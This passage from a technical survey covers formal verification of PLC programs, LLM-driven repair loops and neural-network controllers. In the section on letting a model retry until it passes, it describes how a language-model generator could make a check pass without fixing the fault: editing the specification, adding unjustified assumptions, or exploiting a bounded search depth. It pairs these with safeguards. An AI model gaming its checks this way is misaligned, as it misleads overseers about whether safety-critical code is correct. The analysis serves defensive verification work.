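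The 217 correct verdicts consist of 127 proofs and 90 violations. Only 13 of the proofs involve timers or counters, and the other 114 concern programs whose state is purely Boolean. The expected verdicts aren't fully independent of ESBMC-PLC, because the researchers had used it to cross-check many of them. A comparison with CERN's tool PLCverif, run with NuSMV, provides stronger evidence. PLCverif uses a different translator and checker, and of the 208 programs covered by the correctness theorem, it could run 207 and agreed with ESBMC-PLC on all of them. Errors that both tools share are still possible, but an error in just one translator or engine would probably have caused some disagreement.

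Dantas and colleagues compared the speed of ESBMC-PLC+, an earlier extension of the tool, with that of nuXmv's BDD engine on four programs, each in a safe and an unsafe version. They report that, on programs with many timers, ESBMC-PLC+ was 400 to 2,000 times faster and completed proofs that nuXmv did not finish within the 120-second limit. This is probably because a solver can treat all 65,536 values of a 16-bit timer as one symbolic variable, while a BDD has to represent the set of reachable values.

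Eight runs are too few to conclude that ESBMC-PLC+ is generally faster. The comparison also omits IC3, another nuXmv engine that might do better on these programs. The engine matters in PLCverif too, because its default checker, CBMC, searches only to a bounded depth. A report that a program "passed PLCverif" is therefore incomplete without the engine and, for CBMC, the depth.

#### Hidden trigger conditions

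Some faults stay dormant until a particular combination of inputs or counter values occurs, and an attacker can insert code like this so that it passes commissioning tests. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+*, tested whether a model checker could find such code. On a public set of 30 harmless and 30 malicious programs, it found all 30 malicious ones, and each counterexample showed the condition that activates the hidden code. On an archived benchmark modelled on a water-treatment plant, it found 149 of 150, with no false alarms.

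On a later version of that benchmark, which included multiplication of variables inside loops, detection fell to 49 percent because the solver timed out. An auditor who counted timeouts as passes would have approved about half of the malicious programs.

Translation was just as important, because the hidden code was inside function blocks, which earlier translators had dropped. Without those blocks, the harmless and malicious programs looked identical to the checker. Even with the blocks included, Dantas and colleagues can detect malicious code only if it runs without end or violates a stated requirement.

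### Running verified programs in sequence

Robots and batch processes often run several short programs one after another. Programs that pass a safety check separately can still fail it when run in sequence, and there can be too many sequences to check them all. Yang and colleagues, whose method translates robot programs into automata, still state in the abstract of their November 2025 revision that "any arbitrary combination" of verified programs satisfies the safety specifications, but this is not true of safety properties in general.

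Suppose a tank must never receive drinking water after a cleaning agent has entered it. The requirement is G(*a* → G ¬*b*), where *a* is "release the cleaning agent" and *b* is "fill with drinking water". One program does *a*, and another does *c*, which closes the lid, and then *b*. Each passes on its own because the first never fills the tank and the second never releases the agent. Running the first program and then the second produces *a*, *c*, *b*, which violates the requirement.

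The theorem in the original version from October 2024 has an additional condition about the junction between the programs. If a run has been acceptable so far, adding the first program's last state and the second program's first state must not produce a violation. The tank example meets this condition, because neither *a* nor *c* fills the tank. Yang and colleagues' argument still fails for this example, because it concludes that the whole run has no violation if there is none before, at or after the junction. Here the violation starts in the first program and ends in the second, after the junction. The revised abstract doesn't limit the claim to properties for which the argument works.

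The theorem does hold for formulas that restrict single steps or compare two adjacent steps, such as G(*pedestrian* → X ¬*publish velocity*). Every pair of adjacent steps is inside the first program, inside the second or at the junction, and the theorem's assumptions cover all three cases. The seven formulas in the original experiments are all of this kind, so the error doesn't undermine those results. The theorem doesn't hold in general for formulas that refer two steps ahead. For example, G(*p* → X X ¬*q*) fails if the first program ends with *p* and the second does *c* and then *q*.

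For other safety properties, an auditor can carry the relevant history across the junction. Slides from RWTH Aachen define a safety property as regular if a finite automaton can recognise its bad prefixes, which are the finite runs that already violate it. Such an automaton can serve as a monitor alongside the programs. For the tank, the monitor only has to remember whether the agent has entered:

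| Program | Starting with "no agent" | Starting with "agent released" |
|---|---|---|
| Release the agent | ends with "agent released" | ends with "agent released" |
| Close the lid, then fill | ends with "no agent" | violation |

The table shows that filling and then cleaning is allowed, but the reverse isn't. With ten programs and two monitor states, the auditor needs 20 checks, while there are already 1,000 possible sequences of three programs.

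The second program also starts with the variables and outputs left by the first. In *Composing Specifications*, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport explain that a component behaves properly only if its environment does, so its specification should guarantee behavior only under stated assumptions. For instance, the faulty tank program needs two scans to fail if the inlet starts closed, but if an earlier program has left the inlet open, it fails on a first reading of 819. Each program's check must therefore start from every state that its predecessors can leave, unless the predecessors are shown to restore the expected state.

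### Letting a model retry until it passes

Checkers can also help language models write the code. When the checker rejects a program, the model uses the counterexample to try again. LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC introduced such loops for PLC programs in 2024, combining language models with compilers and model checkers.

More recent systems apply the idea to robots and differ mainly in how they use a rejection. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Repair High-Level Robot Controllers from Assumption Violations* presents INPROVF, which describes the controller and its environment in plain language, has a language model propose repairs, and then checks them with formal methods. This is meant to help with state spaces too large for purely formal repair. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* describes a verifier that gives the planner the reason its plan is unsafe instead of only rejecting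 it. In LAD-VF, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) use the checker's feedback to improve the prompt, which avoids retraining the model.

Retraining is the other option. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues had already proposed training language models for autonomous systems with verification instead of human feedback, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*. In later work on robot programs, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 100 driving tasks with programs that had passed the check. The probability of satisfying the three driving requirements rose by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent, but adding one example to the original model's prompt worked equally well. On a different robot and an indoor task, the improvement averaged 30 percent.

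These rates measure compliance with the formulas, not whether the robot completes its task. All three formulas only forbid actions, so a program that does nothing satisfies them. One of them also appears to be wrong as printed:

G(¬(*pedestrian* ∨ *car* ∨ ¬*stop sign*) → X ¬*stop*)

The part before the arrow is true when there is a stop sign but no pedestrian and no car. The formula therefore forbids the robot from stopping at a stop sign on an empty road. This may be a printing error. But if training used the same formula, it would have favoured programs that ignore stop signs, and the measured compliance would still have improved.

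#### Passing without fixing the fault

Suppose the tank generator writes `percent > 80` in the line that closes the inlet, and the checker returns a counterexample with a reading of 819. At least three changes would make the next check pass:

- The generator changes the comparison in the program to `percent >= 80`.
- It changes the definition of *high* in the specification from `adc >= 819` to `adc >= 829`.
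- It adds the assumption that readings from 819 to 828 never occur.

Only the first change fixes the program. The simplest safeguard against the second is to give the generator write access only to the program. The specification, the definitions of its propositions and the translator should stay fixed throughout the loop, and a person should approve any change to them.

New assumptions are harder to forbid, because some of them are correct. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a function reads four bytes from memory without checking that four are available. BMC-Agent starts with the assumption that the function receives a valid address. The checker finds a case with fewer than four bytes, and the language model proposes the stronger assumption that four bytes are always available. The function then passes the check, although its code hasn't changed.

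BMC-Agent accepts such a change only if a separate check, the refinement guard, doesn't reject it. In this example, every input that the known callers can supply must satisfy the new assumption. Those callers check the length beforehand, so the assumption is justified for them. It isn't justified for outside code that calls the function directly, and Sun and colleagues leave open what the function promises such users. In the tank example, the same kind of guard would reject the third change, because the converter can deliver every reading from 819 to 828.

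The check's settings also need protection. BMC-Agent lets a language model choose the search depth, the time limit and some of the properties to check. This helps the tool handle large systems but could also weaken the check. Its safeguards include a fixed list of functions that the language model can't remove from the analysis. If the checker reports success without checking any condition, the tool records the result as inconclusive. An audit should also set a minimum depth and a list of mandatory checks in advance.

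Even with everything fixed, repeated attempts can unintentionally exploit weaknesses in the check. If the checker searches only 20 scans, it rejects programs that fail within those scans and accepts those that fail later, so a generator that keeps producing faulty programs will eventually produce one that fails after scan 20. The same applies to anything the translator overlooks. A full proof removes the scan limit but doesn't cover what the translator overlooks, so the auditor should record the number of attempts and check the final program again with a different translator and engine. This recheck should also include requirements that the loop never used, especially those that demand action, such as opening the tank's inlet when the reading is 624 or less.

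## Extracting a finite-state machine from a trained policy

A trained policy has no program statements to translate, so an auditor who wants a finite-state model has to derive it from the policy's behaviour or internal numbers. The main difficulty is memory. For tasks that need memory, such as running the tank, engineers often use a recurrent neural network, which keeps a vector of real numbers, updates it at every step from the new observation, and uses it to choose the next action.

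Nothing in training forces this vector to be readable. The network may store "the inlet is open" as a slight shift in twenty numbers, and two visits to the same situation usually produce slightly different vectors. A computer can represent only finitely many vectors, but 32 numbers of 32 bits each have 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations. Someone has to group these vectors into a manageable number of states before a checker can search them.

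### Compressing the memory into a few values

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, do the grouping with a method called quantised bottleneck insertion:

1. Run the trained policy and record its memory vector and the features it computes from each observation. For Atari games, the researchers also made the policy act randomly 30 percent of the time in part of each run, so that the data would include more unusual situations.
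2. Train two small networks, one for memory and one for observations. Each compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Every position in the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both networks into the policy, so that memory and observations pass through the codes at every step.
4. If the policy now performs worse, retrain it to reproduce the original network's action probabilities.
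5. Run the quantised policy and record every transition. Each distinct memory code becomes a state, each distinct observation code becomes an input symbol, and the recorded transitions fill a table.
6. Minimise the table by merging states that behave alike and observation symbols that have the same effect.

The researchers tried four combinations of code lengths per game:

| Game | Original score | Score of the machine | States before merging | States after | Input symbols after |
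|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |

An auditor can learn from some of these machines even without a specification. The Pong policy doesn't need memory, because each input symbol leads to the same state regardless of the previous state. The Bowling policy ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions. If the machine extracted from an industrial controller had only one input symbol, the auditor would know that the controller ignored its sensors in all the recorded runs.

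The loss in Breakout happens because the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the quantised policy never presses it. It waits until the game times out. Koul and colleagues attribute this to poor reconstruction of rare situations. Audits are often about rare situations, so good average reconstruction isn't enough.

Small errors can also make the machine much larger. One of the researchers' test networks had to recognise strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which takes four states. The method recovered four states with 16 positions in the memory code, but when the code had only 8, accuracy fell to 96 percent and the minimised machine had 115 states. An unexpectedly large machine may therefore be the result of extraction errors rather than a complicated policy.

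### Blank entries and merged states

The table in step 5 contains only transitions that occurred in the recorded runs. Suppose a recurrent network has learned to run the tank but has one fault. On the fifth high reading in a row, it opens the inlet and keeps it open while the readings stay high.

The recorded runs never contain more than three high readings in a row. The table therefore has three states for a full tank, Full-1, Full-2 and Full-3, all with the alarm on and the inlet closed. The entry for another high reading in Full-3 is blank. Koul and colleagues minimise tables with a 1959 method by Marvin Paull and Stephen Unger, which can fill a blank with whatever entry lets more states merge. Here it can merge the three full states into one that returns to itself on a high reading. This produces the correct three-state table for the tank, which passes the check even though the network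 is faulty.

A safer approach is to send every blank to an "unknown" state in which any output is possible. The check then fails after four high readings. When the auditor replays this run on the network, the inlet stays closed, so the counterexample is spurious. The auditor adds the observed step as Full-4. The next counterexample has five high readings, and the network does open the inlet when the auditor replays it.

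Another option is to compute the missing entries by running the quantised network on every pair of memory code and observation code. For a Pong machine with 380 states and 374 symbols, this takes only 142,120 evaluations. However, an evaluation can produce a memory code that never occurred in the recorded runs, which adds another row to the table. A code with 64 positions has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values, so the table may grow too large to be practical.

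*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that merging changes behaviour in practice. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with random variation, minimisation reduced one machine from 1,389 states to 19, and its score fell from 204.9 to 147. Merging truly equivalent states can't change the score, so the blanks are a likely cause. In seven Atari games without randomness, where a policy sees much the same game every time, the scores didn't change.

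Minimised machines are also harder to review. Danesh and colleagues show Pong frames that look different to a person but lead to the same minimised state. They prefer to keep the large machine and simplify only the diagram, for example by drawing a long unbranched sequence as a single arrow. This works less well when the environment is random. In preliminary tests on randomised Atari games, different episodes mostly went through different states, so a table recorded from some episodes would describe little of a new one.

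Merging can also destroy information needed to check the specification. Koul and colleagues' minimisation compares actions, so it may merge a state reached by a high reading with one reached by a low reading if the policy acts the same way afterwards. To prevent this, the auditor should include the truth values of *high* and the other propositions in each state's label. The auditor should also check that each learned observation code determines these truth values. A code that covers readings from 810 to 825, for example, doesn't determine whether *high* is true. For a simple sensor, it's better to set the ranges by hand at the specification's thresholds.

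### Checking the machine against a partially observed model

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) presents a loop that uses the extracted machine to check the policy and can also improve it. The method requires a model of the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which actions have random effects and several states can look the same to the controller. Combining the POMDP with the extracted controller leaves no choice of action open, so a model checker can compute the exact probability that a run satisfies the specification.

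If the probability is too low, the checker identifies the critical combinations of environment state and controller memory. Carr and colleagues then check how the controller chooses actions there. If it chooses almost at random, the network probably hasn't learned what to do, and they retrain it on examples that start from those states. If it strongly favors wrong actions, they give the extracted controller more memory. The paper's outline reverses these two cases, but its detailed description and worked example match the account given here.

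In that example, three states look identical to the controller, which must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller that has one memory state and always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its choice is firm, so the method adds memory. A controller that has two memory states and alternates between up and down meets the specification.

Adding memory can make the controller much larger, because a code with *B* positions allows up to 3ᴮ memory states, which is 27 for three positions and 59,049 for ten. The controllers in the experiments used far fewer. For a navigation task with 160,000 states, the method found a controller with nine memory states that had a 0.98 probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle. Carr and colleagues claim results within 2 percent of the optimum, but their table contains exceptions. On one 25-state grid, the extracted controller's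 expected cost was 5.91, which is 9 percent higher than the 5.42 achieved by a conventional solver.

### Fitting a controller to sampled runs

You can also learn a controller from recorded observations and actions alone, without using the network's internal numbers. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) does this with over a million recorded steps per policy.

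One of their two methods is Alergia, an algorithm from 1994. It arranges the runs in a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a path. It then merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what happened after them. If the network behaves like a finite-state controller, Alergia finds that controller in the limit of unlimited data. With limited data, a node that few runs reach has too few observations for the test to detect a difference, so Alergia tends to merge rare behaviour into common behaviour. If five high readings in a row occurred only twice in a million steps, the extracted machine would probably not show the tank network's fault.

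The other method, SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first. The second network's memory is always one of a fixed set of nodes, whose maximum number the researchers choose. They then evaluate this network for every combination of node and observation, so the table has no blanks. But entries for combinations that never occurred are extrapolated, and the original network may act differently there.

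Hudák and colleagues estimated the original networks' performance by simulation and computed that of the extracted controllers exactly. Higher values are better, and the values for *intercept* and *drone* are probabilities of success:

| Problem | Network | Alergia (average nodes) | SIG (average nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *maze-10* | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| *rocks-16* | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
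| *network-5-10-8* | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| *intercept-16* | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
| *drone-2-8-1* | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

The losses are small considering that three memory nodes replace a vector of real numbers. They can be larger when one policy must handle many variants of an environment. In one such task, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. When the researchers removed the discrete memory from the imitating network, it matched the original, so the limited memory had caused the gap.

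During training, the simulator replaced any forbidden action with a random permitted one. When sampling the network for the extraction, the researchers instead removed forbidden actions from its choices. The extracted controller therefore describes the network together with this filter, and an auditor who keeps the network has to make sure that the device has the same filter.

### Extraction by queries

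Recorded runs cover only the inputs that happened to occur, but an auditor who can run the network at will can choose others. Dana Angluin's algorithm L\*, published in 1987, builds a finite-state machine from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the output after a given input sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, returns a sequence on which it fails.

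For the tank network, let the inputs be low, middle and high, for the three ranges of readings. L\* can begin with ten sequences:

| Readings so far | Output |
|---|---|
| none | inlet closed |
| low | inlet open |
| middle | inlet closed |
| high | alarm, inlet closed |
| low, then low / middle / high | open / open / alarm, closed |
| high, then low / middle / high | open / closed / alarm, closed |

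The machine has three different outputs, so it needs at least three states. L\* represents these states with the sequences "none", "low" and "high". Every one-step extension of these sequences gives one of the same three outputs, so L\* proposes the three-state table from the start. This proposal is wrong for the faulty network, and the equivalence query should return five high readings as a counterexample. L\* would then split the Full state.

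The auditor can answer a membership query by running the network. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) calls equivalence queries generally intractable for neural networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximate them by comparing the L\* machine with a second machine built directly from the network's memory. At first, the second machine treats all memory vectors as one state. The method explores both machines in parallel, and when they classify a sequence differently, it runs the network on that sequence. If the L\* machine is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the second machine is wrong, the method splits one of its states.

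Extraction can find errors that ordinary tests miss. One network, trained to recognise balanced parentheses, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training examples correctly. The method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, while random sampling with the same 400-second limit found none. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples correctly but accepted "25.net".

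The two machines can agree and still both be wrong. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on small random languages, and in 36 cases the method recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. In one of the others, it stopped at a two-state machine that matched the network poorly. A different problem arises when a network has learned something irregular: the machine keeps growing. For the email network, L\* had reached a machine with 134 states when time ran out, and that machine's accuracy on the training data was close to chance.

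Continuous sensors add another difficulty. The three ranges are exact for the tank program, but a network might respond differently to 620 than to 300, and an auditor who always uses 300 for "low" would miss this. With one sensor, the auditor can try all 1,024 readings from each memory state that the queries reach. With several sensors there are too many combinations to try, so the auditor would need a method that analyses the network itself.

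### Decision trees for policies without memory

If a policy has no memory, a decision tree may be enough. A tree is a set of nested `IF` statements that compare inputs with thresholds, so the auditor can translate it like ordinary code.

Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a well-known method for extracting a decision tree from a trained network, in 2018. VIPER lets the current tree control the simulator, records which action the network would have chosen in each situation, and fits a new tree to all the data so far. The tree controls the simulator because its mistakes lead to situations that the network alone would never reach. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where the worst action is much worse than the best one. The researchers used it to produce a tree that provably never loses a simplified game of Pong.

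An extracted tree can misplace a threshold where the data have a gap. Suppose a memoryless network correctly closes the inlet at 819 and above, but the data contain no readings between 810 and 840. A typical tree-fitting algorithm puts the threshold halfway, at 825, so the tree leaves the inlet open for readings from 819 to 824. The checker then finds a violation in the tree that the network doesn't have. Querying the network on readings in the gap would correct the threshold.

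Adding the previous inlet command as an input gives the tree a simple memory, which is enough for the tank controller. This doesn't help with a recurrent network that stores something else, such as the number of high readings so far.

### What agreement is worth

Reports on extraction often give fidelity, the share of steps at which the extracted machine and the network output the same action. Even at 99.5 percent fidelity, a 1,000-step run has only about a 0.7 percent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of matching throughout, if mismatches are independent. For 90 percent of such runs to match throughout, fidelity would have to be about 99.99 percent.

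Errors usually aren't independent. They may cluster in a few situations, like the restart in Breakout, so that more runs match completely than if errors were independent, but the machine fails every time in the same situation. During the measurement, a wrong action by the machine has no consequences if the network controls the plant and the machine only receives the same observations, but if the machine controls the plant, one wrong action can lead to situations that neither has encountered before.

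Equal scores are even weaker evidence that two controllers behave alike. Danesh and colleagues removed branches from their Atari machines and kept each change if the score didn't fall beyond a set tolerance. For all seven games, this produced fixed action sequences that did not depend on the screen. One Bowling machine still scored 60 after losing all five decision points where its behaviour had depended on the screen. Two controllers can therefore get the same score while responding differently to their inputs, and a safety specification may concern those responses.

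#### Random samples

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, shows how random samples can replace equivalence queries. The auditor draws independent runs and compares the outputs of machine and network. If they agree on all runs, the auditor accepts the machine. For the *i*-th proposed machine, this number of runs is enough:

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

Here ε is the largest acceptable share of runs with a disagreement, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of accepting a machine that disagrees on more than that share. Such a machine passes *q* comparisons with probability at most (1 − ε)^*q*. The formula sets *q* so that this probability is at most δ/2^*i* for the *i*-th proposal, and these bounds add up to at most δ over all proposals.

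For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the auditor needs 369 runs to test the first proposal and 993 to test the tenth. If ε were one in a million, the first proposal would need about 3.7 million runs. Each sample should be a whole run, because the steps within a run depend on each other.

The result applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Suppose each run has five random readings between 0 and 1023. Only about 0.03 percent of these runs have five high readings, so 369 runs would have about an 89 percent chance of missing the tank network's fault. The bound still holds, since the disagreement rate is far below 1 percent. In a real plant, however, a full tank can give high readings for minutes, and the fault would appear almost every time the tank filled.

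#### Conformance test suites

Conformance testing chooses the input sequences systematically. In a standard method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow described in the 1970s, the tests reach every state of the extracted machine, take every transition from it, and then apply every sequence of *k* further inputs. If several states have the same output, each test also ends with inputs that distinguish them. If the network behaves like a machine with at most *k* more states than the extracted one and passes all tests, the two are equivalent.

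The three-state tank machine needs 7 × 3ᵏ sequences:

| Assumed maximum number of states in the network | Sequences | Longest sequence | Finds the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | no |
| 5 | 63 | 4 | no |
| 7 | 567 | 6 | yes |
| 13 | 413,343 | 12 | yes |

The faulty network behaves like a machine with seven states, so 567 sequences are guaranteed to find the fault. But the auditor doesn't know the number of states in advance, and passing the tests can't confirm it. A network with real-valued memory might count to fifty before it misbehaves. The audit record should therefore state the assumed maximum number of states together with the result. The guarantee also assumes that the network treats all readings within each range alike.

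### Deploying the machine or keeping the network

Once an extracted machine has passed the check, engineers can install it in place of the network. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that engineers used to establish by hand, in an ad hoc way, that a system matched its model. If the extracted machine is the controller, engineers largely avoid this problem for the control logic, although the machine still has to compile and run correctly.

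Blank entries and merged states then matter much less. The engineers can give each blank a cautious default, such as closing the inlet, and check the completed table. If the table satisfies the specification, it doesn't matter for safety whether the network would have acted differently.

The main drawback of extraction is that the machine can perform worse than the original network. In Koul and colleagues' experiments, the extracted machines scored 45 to 51 percent less than the network in Breakout and 21 to 43 percent less in Space Invaders, but no less in Pong. For Hudák and colleagues' *drone* problem, the probability of success fell from 0.61 to 0.58. Checking the machine against a specification that only forbids actions won't reveal such losses, so it needs functional tests as well.

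Some extracted machines still depend on a neural network. Koul and colleagues' Atari machines need one to turn each image into an input symbol, and the proof doesn't cover that step. If the network assigns an image with a pedestrian to the symbol for an empty road, the machine will act as if the road were empty, even if its response to that symbol has been proved correct.

If the engineers keep the original policy network because it performs better, a proof about the extracted machine is only evidence about the network. The strength of that evidence depends on the sampled runs, the assumed number of states and the treatment of blanks. The machine is still useful for finding faults, because the auditor can replay every counterexample on the network.

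Deploying the machine is probably the better choice when the performance loss is acceptable and the inputs are simple sensor readings. If a complete model of the environment exists, constructing a controller from it without training a network is also worth trying. Hudák and colleagues compared their method with SAYNT, a solver that does this. On *rocks-16*, SAYNT reached −36.91, better than both the network and the extracted controllers, but on the much larger *drone* problem it reached only 0.40.

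## Verifying a neural-network controller together with its plant

Sometimes no small machine is faithful enough to a trained policy, or the faithful ones perform too badly to install. The auditor then has to check the network itself. Its inputs are real numbers, so a tool can't search them state by state. It takes a set of inputs and computes a range that is certain to contain every output. If the whole range is acceptable, so is every output. If part of it isn't, the network may produce an unacceptable output, or the range may just be too wide.

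### Bounding a small network

Many controllers use the function relu(z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Two such units are enough to show the problem:

*y* = relu(2*a* − *b*) − relu(*a*), with *a* and *b* between 0 and 1.

Interval propagation computes the range of each intermediate value from the ranges before it. Here 2*a* − *b* lies in [−1, 2], so the first term lies in [0, 2]. The second term lies in [0, 1], and subtracting gives [−1, 2] for *y*. The true range is [−0.5, 1]. The computed range is too wide because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both contain *a*. For *y* to reach 2, *a* would have to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. If the requirement were that *y* stays above −0.75, the network would satisfy it, but interval propagation couldn't prove it.

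One remedy is to split on the sign of 2*a* − *b*. If it is at least 0, then *y* = *a* − *b*, and since *b* can't exceed 2*a*, the values run from −0.5 to 1. If it is negative, then *y* = −*a* with *a* below 0.5, so *y* stays between −0.5 and 0. The exact range is therefore −0.5 to 1. However, every unit whose sign is undetermined can double the number of cases, and 300 such units allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this growth as the main limit on checking networks with general-purpose solvers.

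Another remedy is to keep each value as a linear function of the inputs. Since *a* is never negative, relu(*a*) is *a*. Write *z* for 2*a* − *b*. Between −1 and 2, relu(*z*) never rises above the line 2(*z* + 1)/3, which gives *y* ≤ (*a* − 2*b* + 2)/3 ≤ 1. For the lower bound, any line *kz* with *k* between 0 and 1 never rises above relu(*z*). Choosing *k* = 1 gives *y* ≥ *a* − *b* ≥ −1, which is no better than the interval bound, but *k* = ½ gives *y* ≥ −*b*/2 ≥ −0.5. The linear bounds are exact here without splitting, provided the tool finds the right slope. In larger networks, some gap usually remains even with the best slopes.

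Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how α,β-CROWN, a leading tool, combines linear bounds with splitting. If the bound for a box of inputs is inconclusive, the tool cuts the box into smaller ones and bounds each of them, handling tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. In the example, one cut at *a* = 0.5 is enough. Below it, plain intervals already give [−0.5, 1]. Above it, 2*a* − *b* can't be negative, so *y* = *a* − *b*, which has the same range. The amount of computation depends on the number of inputs. Halving each of 12 inputs gives 4,096 boxes, and halving each again gives almost 17 million.

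### Following the loop step by step

Most requirements concern the plant, so bounding the network's output is not enough to check them. Closed-loop reachability analysis starts with a set of plant states, bounds the commands the network can give in those states, bounds the states the plant can then reach by the next command, and repeats. If none of these sets of states contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe up to the last step computed.

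Suppose *x* is the water level's deviation from a target, in centimetres. A network computes the correction *u* = −*x*/2, and the plant adds it, so the deviation halves at every step. The level starts within 1 cm of the target. Intervals put *u* in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding this to [−1, 1] gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The computed set has grown although the real one has shrunk:

| Steps | True largest deviation | Bound from intervals | Bound from *u* = −*x*/2 ± 0.1 |
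|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.20 |

The interval for *u* is the tightest possible, so a better analysis of the network alone wouldn't help. The bound grows rapidly because the calculation doesn't use the fact that *u* is negative whenever *x* is positive. The calculation in the last column includes this relation, and its bound settles near 0.2 even with an error of 0.1 at every step.

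Tools for real plants preserve the relation in a similar way. Many describe the reachable set with a Taylor model, a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the remaining error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that pushing linear Taylor models through a network layer by layer accumulates error, because each layer's approximation ignores the layers after it. It instead handles the network with CROWN, which works backwards from the output and often gives much tighter bounds for a moderate amount of extra computation.

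### Certificates instead of steps

A ten-step reachability analysis covers only those ten steps, however tight its bounds are. A certificate is a function of the plant's state that covers all future steps if it passes one check over a region of states.

A Lyapunov function *V* shows that the loop settles at a target state. Writing *x*′ for the state that follows *x*, the conditions in the CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues are:

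- *V* is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else in the region.
- *V*(*x*′) < *V*(*x*) for every state in the region except the target.

The run must also stay in the region where someone has checked these conditions. The usual solution is to limit the claim to starting states with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c*, where *c* is small enough that they all lie inside the region. For the water level, *V*(*x*) = *x*² works because each step divides *V*(*x*) by four.

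The check is hardest near the target. With the bound *u* = −*x*/2 ± 0.1, the next deviation could be as large as |*x*|/2 + 0.1, which is smaller than |*x*| only if |*x*| exceeds 0.2. Closer to the target, the tool can't confirm the decrease even though it happens. The tutorial's sample code therefore allows a small tolerance by requiring *V*(*x*′) < 0.9 *V*(*x*) + 10⁻⁶, which shows that *V* eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ but not that it reaches 0. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) closes this gap for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over the chosen region, and a standard eigenvalue test showed that the loop is stable close to the target.

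A barrier function *B* shows that the loop never becomes unsafe. It must be at least 0 in every initial state and negative in every unsafe state, and no step may lead from *B* ≥ 0 to *B* < 0. If a deviation of more than 1 cm is unsafe, *B*(*x*) = 1 − |*x*| meets these conditions even with the rough bound, because a state within 1 cm leads to one within 0.6 cm. Safety can therefore be much easier to prove than convergence.

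For plants that change continuously, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, state the condition for a control barrier function. The plant follows d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, and every state with *B*(*x*) ≥ 0 must be safe and satisfy

∇*B*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) + max over *u* of ∇*B*(*x*)·*g*(*x*)*u* + α(*B*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

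Here ∇*B* is the gradient of *B*, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Where *B* = 0, the condition means that some permitted command keeps *B* from falling. This proves that a safe command exists but not that the trained policy chooses it, a distinction an auditor can easily miss. To cover the policy, the auditor has to check the condition at the policy's own command instead of taking the maximum, or engineers have to add a filter that overrides commands violating the condition. If the device holds each command until the next sample, the proof must also cover the time between samples.

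Researchers often train *V* or *B* as a second neural network, check it, add any counterexamples to the training data and repeat. Only the final check needs to be sound, but it is also the bottleneck. Vertovec and colleagues report that exact solvers scale poorly as the network or the number of plant variables grows. They instead compute linear bounds on *B* and its gradient, refine the inconclusive regions, and verify larger networks than the solver-based methods could. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on the function's curvature, since intervals are often too wide to be useful on large regions. With any of these methods, a failed check doesn't show that the loop is unsafe, because tighter bounds or a different certificate might still succeed.

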